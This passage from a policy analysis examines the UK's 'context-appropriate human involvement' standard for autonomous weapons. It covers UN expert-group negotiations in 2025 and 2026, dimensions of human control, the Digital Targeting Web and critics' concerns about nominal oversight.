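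This reply works for the legal minimum. A weapon that nobody can direct at a military target is unlawful, whatever the ministry thinks of the human involvement in it. But the law does not specify how much a commander must know about the target area, or how recent that knowledge must be. The UN expert group did not settle this in 2023. Its main conclusion was that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, which adds little to the law itself. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, called the group's report disappointing.

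The legal standard comes from outside the ministry, but in the UK the ministry's own lawyers are the first to apply it, in Article 36 reviews.

In 2016 the campaign group Article 36 recommended that states define lethal autonomous weapons as systems with elements of autonomy and "without the necessary forms of human control". The UK's definition is circular in the same way. But Article 36 wanted states to work out together which forms were necessary, while the UK decides for itself what to require above the legal minimum. The charge of circularity is fair for that part of the UK's standard.

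### Control in name only

Even an agreed standard can fail if the person involved has no real influence. In March 2024, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned the UN expert group about "nominal" human control. Without clear requirements, it said, states would build weapons whose human oversight was "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" only in name, and a person's presence would make the weapons look lawful without making them safer. People tend to defer more to a machine's suggestions as the machine becomes more autonomous, a tendency known as automation bias. The centre wanted the person to understand the context and to have the mental and physical capacity to challenge what the system suggests or does.

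The warning applies to the campaigners' "meaningful" as much as to the UK's "context-appropriate", but it exposes a weakness in the UK's emphasis on accountability. The UK says that commanders and operators remain accountable however autonomous a weapon is, but being accountable for a mistake does not mean they could have prevented it. Boardman and McNeish mention the term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose role is largely to absorb blame. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the ministry's ethics advisers raised a related concern in December 2025. They said AI might narrow people's opportunities to influence a system's output, so there must be ways for people to disagree with it.

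Boardman and McNeish offer a way to tell real control from nominal control. Their paper, which carries a disclaimer that it is not ministry policy, sets out six dimensions that an earlier NATO team developed. A person has more control the more they have:

1. freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
2. the ability to change the system's behaviour, either live or through limits set beforehand;
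3. time to take in information, decide and act;
4. an accurate understanding of the situation;
5. an understanding of the system's state and the reasons for its recommendations;
6. the ability to predict what the system will do and how the environment will affect it.

Each item on the list is a matter of degree, and the scientists do not say how much is enough. The list is still more useful than an adjective, because a project team can test each item with real operators.

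### Two illustrative cases

Two hypothetical weapons show how the dimensions work. The first is a ship's defensive system, set to automatic. The ship's radar detects a missile 30 km away, approaching at about 1.7 km per second, so it will arrive in about 17.6 seconds. The second is a loitering munition, which circles until it finds something to attack. It searches 100 square km on the edge of a town for six hours, looking for a type of military vehicle.

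| Dimension | Ship's defensive system | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether to switch to automatic; after detection, only whether to stop it | Whether and where to launch; afterwards, whether to call it off |
| Ability to change behaviour | Limits on speed, course and direction; an off switch | Limits on area, duration and target type; recall if the radio link works |
| Time | Under 18 seconds after detection, but perhaps hours beforehand | Up to six hours, though perhaps only seconds once it finds a target |
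| Understanding of the situation | Usually good on the open sea | Good at launch, then increasingly out of date |
| Understanding of the system | A few measurable triggers | Possibly image recognition that nobody can fully explain |
| Prediction | It will fire at fast objects heading for the ship | Nobody knows which vehicle it will hit, or when |

On the ship, asking an officer to approve each shot would give them control in name only. If the officer took ten seconds to study the screen, the missile would cover 17 km in that time, leaving less than eight seconds to fire and hit it. People have to exercise control earlier, for example by setting a rule that the system ignores anything slower than 1 km per second. That rule would exclude airliners, which fly at roughly a quarter of that speed.

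This can probably meet both standards. The commander understands the surroundings and what triggers the system, switches it on deliberately and is accountable for the result. Article 36 also lists a "potential for timely intervention" among its key elements, which 18 seconds barely allows. If the ship left the open sea for a busy port, both standards would require a new assessment, under JSP 936 because the context had changed, and under meaningful human control because the commander's earlier judgement would no longer fit the next attack.

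The munition is a harder case. If its search area is a square, each side is 10 km long, and a car at 40 km per hour can cross it in 15 minutes. The traffic could therefore change completely 24 times during the six-hour search. Boardman and McNeish suggest that a system acting without supervision should give people a sufficiently accurate understanding of the likely future situation. For this munition, that means forecasting six hours of movement near a town.

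The UK's standard could still allow it, because trained people would have limited the area, duration and type of target, lawyers would have reviewed the weapon, and a commander would be accountable. Article 36 would probably object that a judgement made before launch is not an adequate basis for a strike in the sixth hour. If the munition could strike several vehicles in different places, the group would probably also count these as separate attacks, each needing its own judgement.

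The UK might also reject the munition, because the ministry's argument about hypersonic missiles does not apply when a person has time to supervise the search. That person could approve the target from a live picture, which would meet both standards if they had long enough to look properly. Limits alone might also meet both standards if the munition searched an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes.

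The two standards are most likely to lead to different decisions when an enemy jams the radio link. Article 36's standard would then require a much smaller search area and a shorter search, or a decision not to launch. Under the UK's standard, the threat and the lack of a link are part of the context, and the ministry could treat them as reasons to rely on the limits set before launch. It has not publicly stated a maximum search area or time.

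## The phrase under pressure in Geneva and London, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the UN expert group worked on the "rolling text", its draft of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. By then the UK's adjective, "context-appropriate", had entered the discussion, but with nouns other than "involvement". In May 2025 the group's chair gave delegates a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", along with a revised draft dated 12 May.

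### "Judgement and control" instead of "involvement"

An engineer who tests a missile's sensor is, in a sense, involved in every later attack with that missile, but makes no judgement about any of them. "Judgement" requires someone to weigh up an attack, and "control" requires someone who can change what happens. The UK could probably accept both words, since it had told the UN in 2024 that human involvement must result in meaningful human control. But control itself would then be required, and a state could not meet that requirement by listing the people who took part.

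The chair also asked whether human control must be direct, or whether indirect control, including control before a weapon selects its target, can sometimes be enough. The UK had answered a similar question in 2022, when it accepted limits fixed in advance as an alternative to supervision. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, replied that absolute control was unnecessary but that timing mattered. A kill switch gives meaningful control only if the operator has time to use it. Limits are less effective the earlier they are set, because the person using the weapon has to judge at the time of a specific attack whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

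Human Rights Watch also objected to "context-appropriate" because it lets the context determine the level of human judgement and control. It argued that the level of judgement and control should instead determine whether a context is suitable for a weapon. If an enemy jammed the radio link, for example, the UK's wording could let the ministry rely on limits set before launch, whereas Human Rights Watch's argument would rule out a launch near a town. Human Rights Watch's approach would be safer, because a difficult situation could not lower the standard, and it could still allow the use of a ship's gun on the open sea.

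Human Rights Watch doubted that weapons approved for use in safe places would be used only there. Supporters of cluster munitions had often said that armies could use them safely against tanks in a desert, but states that had these weapons repeatedly used them in cities and towns. The example is a good warning against relying on promises about context, though armies have misused many lawful weapons in the same way.

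By September 2026 paragraph 36 of the draft gave human judgement and control some definite content. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists four components, and the UK's published position covers them unevenly:

| Component of paragraph 36 | The UK's published position |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical | The UK says commanders remain accountable however autonomous the weapon is. |
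| Limits on what the weapon may attack, where, for how long, how often and on what scale | JSP 936 requires constraints but lets each team choose the kind. |
| Assurance that only a person can change the target and mission parameters | The government did not rule on this when Article 36 asked about it. |
| The ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon | The government agreed to train operators to override weapons, which assumes that the weapons allow it. |

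The third component would prohibit a weapon whose targets can change after activation without a person's approval, one of the five cases in Minor's questions. The fourth might exclude the Harpy, because operators cannot always deactivate it remotely.

In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked delegates to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the draft's introduction to a set of measures on reviews, testing and bias, so that the measures could themselves become law. The campaign welcomed a paragraph on understanding a weapon's effects in its context of use, but warned that realistic simulations can indicate behaviour only for simpler, deterministic systems. This is a problem for the UK, which relies on testing when nobody can explain a machine-learning system's individual decisions. If the campaign is right, testing provides weaker evidence about those systems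 than about simpler ones.

### The UK and the call for negotiations

On 5 September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was ready for formal negotiations. France, Germany and other NATO members signed, but the UK did not. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* contrasts this silence with that May, when the UK helped lead a joint statement in New York calling the Geneva forum the world's "best opportunity" to make progress. Article 36 believed the statement was meant to keep states from discussing the subject elsewhere. It also recalled that the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, had complained in September 2024 that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules".

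Two months later, in a working paper for the annual meeting of the treaty's members, the United Kingdom (2025) wrote that it had seen a "significant step change" in the quality of the talks and that the rolling text was the group's best chance to fulfil its mandate. It wanted to use the text for "further discussions and deliberations", particularly on how to characterise the weapons and how humanitarian law applies to them, but did not call for negotiations.

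The UK had refused in 2024 to adopt a definition at home, partly because many people would see it as a first step towards a treaty. It is reasonable to want to know what a treaty would cover before negotiating one, but by holding both positions, the UK could keep discussing definitions for a long time without having to accept one.

The expert group adopted a report in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the group described autonomous weapons as those able to identify, select and attack a target without referring the matter to a person. Since the group works by consensus, the UK must at least have allowed this wording, although it had rejected the Lords committee's definition partly because that definition also described what a system could do. The UK may have allowed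 it because a description in an expert report is not binding.

It is less clear how much of paragraph 36 survived. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an article in a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, Løvold (2026) calls the adopted report "heavily watered-down" and blames the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch described the draft before its adoption, so its list shows what states were considering, not necessarily what they agreed.

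### The Seventh Review Conference

The next decision was for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to start negotiations on a new protocol. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, building on the expert group's "set of elements", with a draft due the same year, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. On 22 October, 50 states, again including France and Germany, called for a negotiating mandate, but the UK did not support the call.

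A clear majority at the conference favoured a slower version of the plan, with a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, by Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the text in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. At about two on Saturday morning they were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

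The conference therefore agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is not settled. Any single state can still block a binding text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" while admitting that others might see the glass as half empty.

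Russia did most of the blocking, but the UK did not side with the majority either. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, lists the UK among countries that resisted a binding new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The same list includes France and Germany, which had called for a negotiating mandate a month earlier, so it may combine states with different positions. The description does fit the UK's record since 2018. The result also suits the UK's stated preferences, since the talks stay in Geneva and nothing yet requires it to replace "involvement" with "judgement and control".

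### Exceptional circumstances

In London the pressure came from the war in Ukraine. Barrientos reports in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* that the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested in 2026 that exceptional circumstances might require taking humans out of targeting decisions. Barrientos gives neither Carns's exact words nor the occasion, so the remark is weak evidence of a change in policy.

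Carns's remark might not mark a change in policy. If he meant that a commander might sometimes have to rely on limits set in advance, he was describing the 2022 rule. But if he meant that the UK might use a weapon without any context-appropriate human involvement, he was contradicting its promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons. Both readings are plausible, which shows how little the public can learn from the phrase about who decides on an attack.

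Barrientos also reports that in February 2026 the ministry began reviewing the regulation of autonomous systems, amid worries that the rules were not "fit for the current era". Such rules can cover matters like testing and airspace, so the review may not concern human involvement in attacks at all.

The article quotes Jessica Dorsey, an expert in international law, who argues that reducing human oversight could put "significant pressure" on legal frameworks for responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. The pressure on foreseeability is probably the most serious for the UK, because it is hard to hold a commander accountable for a strike that nobody could have predicted from the limits the commander set.

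Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that during the summer Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister, and Wes Streeting became defence secretary after two others had left in turn. The government remained enthusiastic about military AI. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030. In August Burnham signed an agreement that lets the UK train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership on AI and autonomy with the United States. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the UK uses these systems. They point to a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war.

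### The Digital Targeting Web

The largest British project to raise the question of human control is the Digital Targeting Web, a programme to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons through shared data and AI. The government has announced £1 billion for it and promised a basic version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, finds strong foundations but gaps in putting the plan into practice.

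Officially, people make the decisions. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes the web as a decision support system with three elements: "sensors" that detect threats, "deciders" who choose a response and "effectors" that carry it out. In one example, a warship detects drones heading for an island base and shoots down some of them. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where human deciders confirm the threat and order a jet to intercept. In a second, less explicit example, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position, and the system matches it to the best weapon nearby. A commander hears about the tank early on, but the example ends before anyone gives an order to fire.

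*The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the ministry's brief for industry, gives more detail on the steps it wants to automate. The system "must automatically identify targets using all-source data" and present them to users. Machine learning would rank the targets by risk and mission objectives and recommend actions, while AI would send drones to keep watch. Human operators would then "validate AI outputs" and make sure they complied with the rules of engagement.

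One of its guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". Under it, companies should design for operations at machine speed, but also for explainable systems and permanent records that auditors can check. Another requirement is to keep humans in the loop, but "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Taken literally, this gives the decisions to the machine, which is unfortunate wording in a document that tells companies what to build. The intended meaning is almost certainly that AI should augment human decisions, because the rest of the page has people validating its recommendations.

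The 2022 condition probably does not cover a web that finds a tank automatically but leaves an officer to decide whether to strike it. If software later took over that decision, the web and its weapons together would identify, select and attack targets, even if no single component did all three. It would then matter a great deal whether the ministry assessed the whole chain or each part separately.

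After a tender in July 2025, the Ministry of Defence gave 26 companies contracts to develop AI that supports the Army's targeting decisions. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* notes that the tender concerned "Decide", the middle step of the targeting process. The campaign group calls the UK's phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and thinks it is impossible to know how the policy will work in practice. Its director told Computer Weekly that faster targeting would erode human oversight and inevitably lead to more civilian casualties.

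"Inevitably" is too strong, since better information could also prevent mistakes. But an American case shows how human approval can fail. On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 175 people. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting says the targeting included input from Maven, an AI system operated by Palantir. Neither Maven nor the people who reviewed its data flagged that the site had become a school. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites a Bloomberg investigation, which found that staff had completed checks in days that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. They had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets.

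The error seems to have come from old data, which could also have misled a slower team working without AI, though that team would have had more time to notice it. The US military reportedly aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 reviewers working without a break could spend 72 seconds on each decision, and spending five minutes on each would take 84 reviewers. Both arrangements would meet a requirement to keep a human in the loop, so a useful rule would have to set the ratio of reviewers to targets or the minimum time for each target.

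The UK Ministry of Defence has heard a similar argument from its own advisers. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute spoke to its ethics panel in December 2025 about his research comparing autonomous weapons with AI that supports human decisions. According to the minutes, he said that false information from a support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so safeguards should concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. In the discussion that followed, participants warned that if software designed around the needs of machines takes over legal and ethical checks, human judgement could gradually become less central without anyone deciding to remove it.

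RUSI's researchers are keener on speed but do not dismiss these concerns. They recommend that the Digital Targeting Web "balance assurance with operational pace", and in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* they call for robust safeguards as automation speeds up targeting.

### The ethics panel and the state of the rules

The ethics panel was not meeting often enough to follow these developments closely. The Ministry of Defence promises on its web page about the panel that it will meet "several times a year", but the session of 3 December 2025 was the first since February. Members asked to meet more often so that they could help shape policy. Officials said they had not yet confirmed the panel's future chair, and promised a plan for regular meetings. Drone Wars UK has since reported that an AI Expert Advisory Group has replaced the panel. The old panel published its minutes and included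 Richard Moyes, one of the best-informed critics of the UK's phrase. A new group would be a weaker check if it lacked either published minutes or such a critic.

At the same meeting the ministry said it wanted to update its 2022 approach to AI because of the arrival of ChatGPT and the threats identified in the 2025 defence review. It described the update as a chance to reaffirm its ethical principles. Members wanted the new document to explain the terms "AI Assurance" and "Responsible AI", and to say more about the human's legal and moral role. The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" does not appear in the minutes.

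The rules have changed less than the technology. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the officers responsible for the ethical use of AI, still presents JSP 936 as the source of detailed directives. The version listed in the policy database AGORA, the ministry's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), predates the government's announcement of the Digital Targeting Web.
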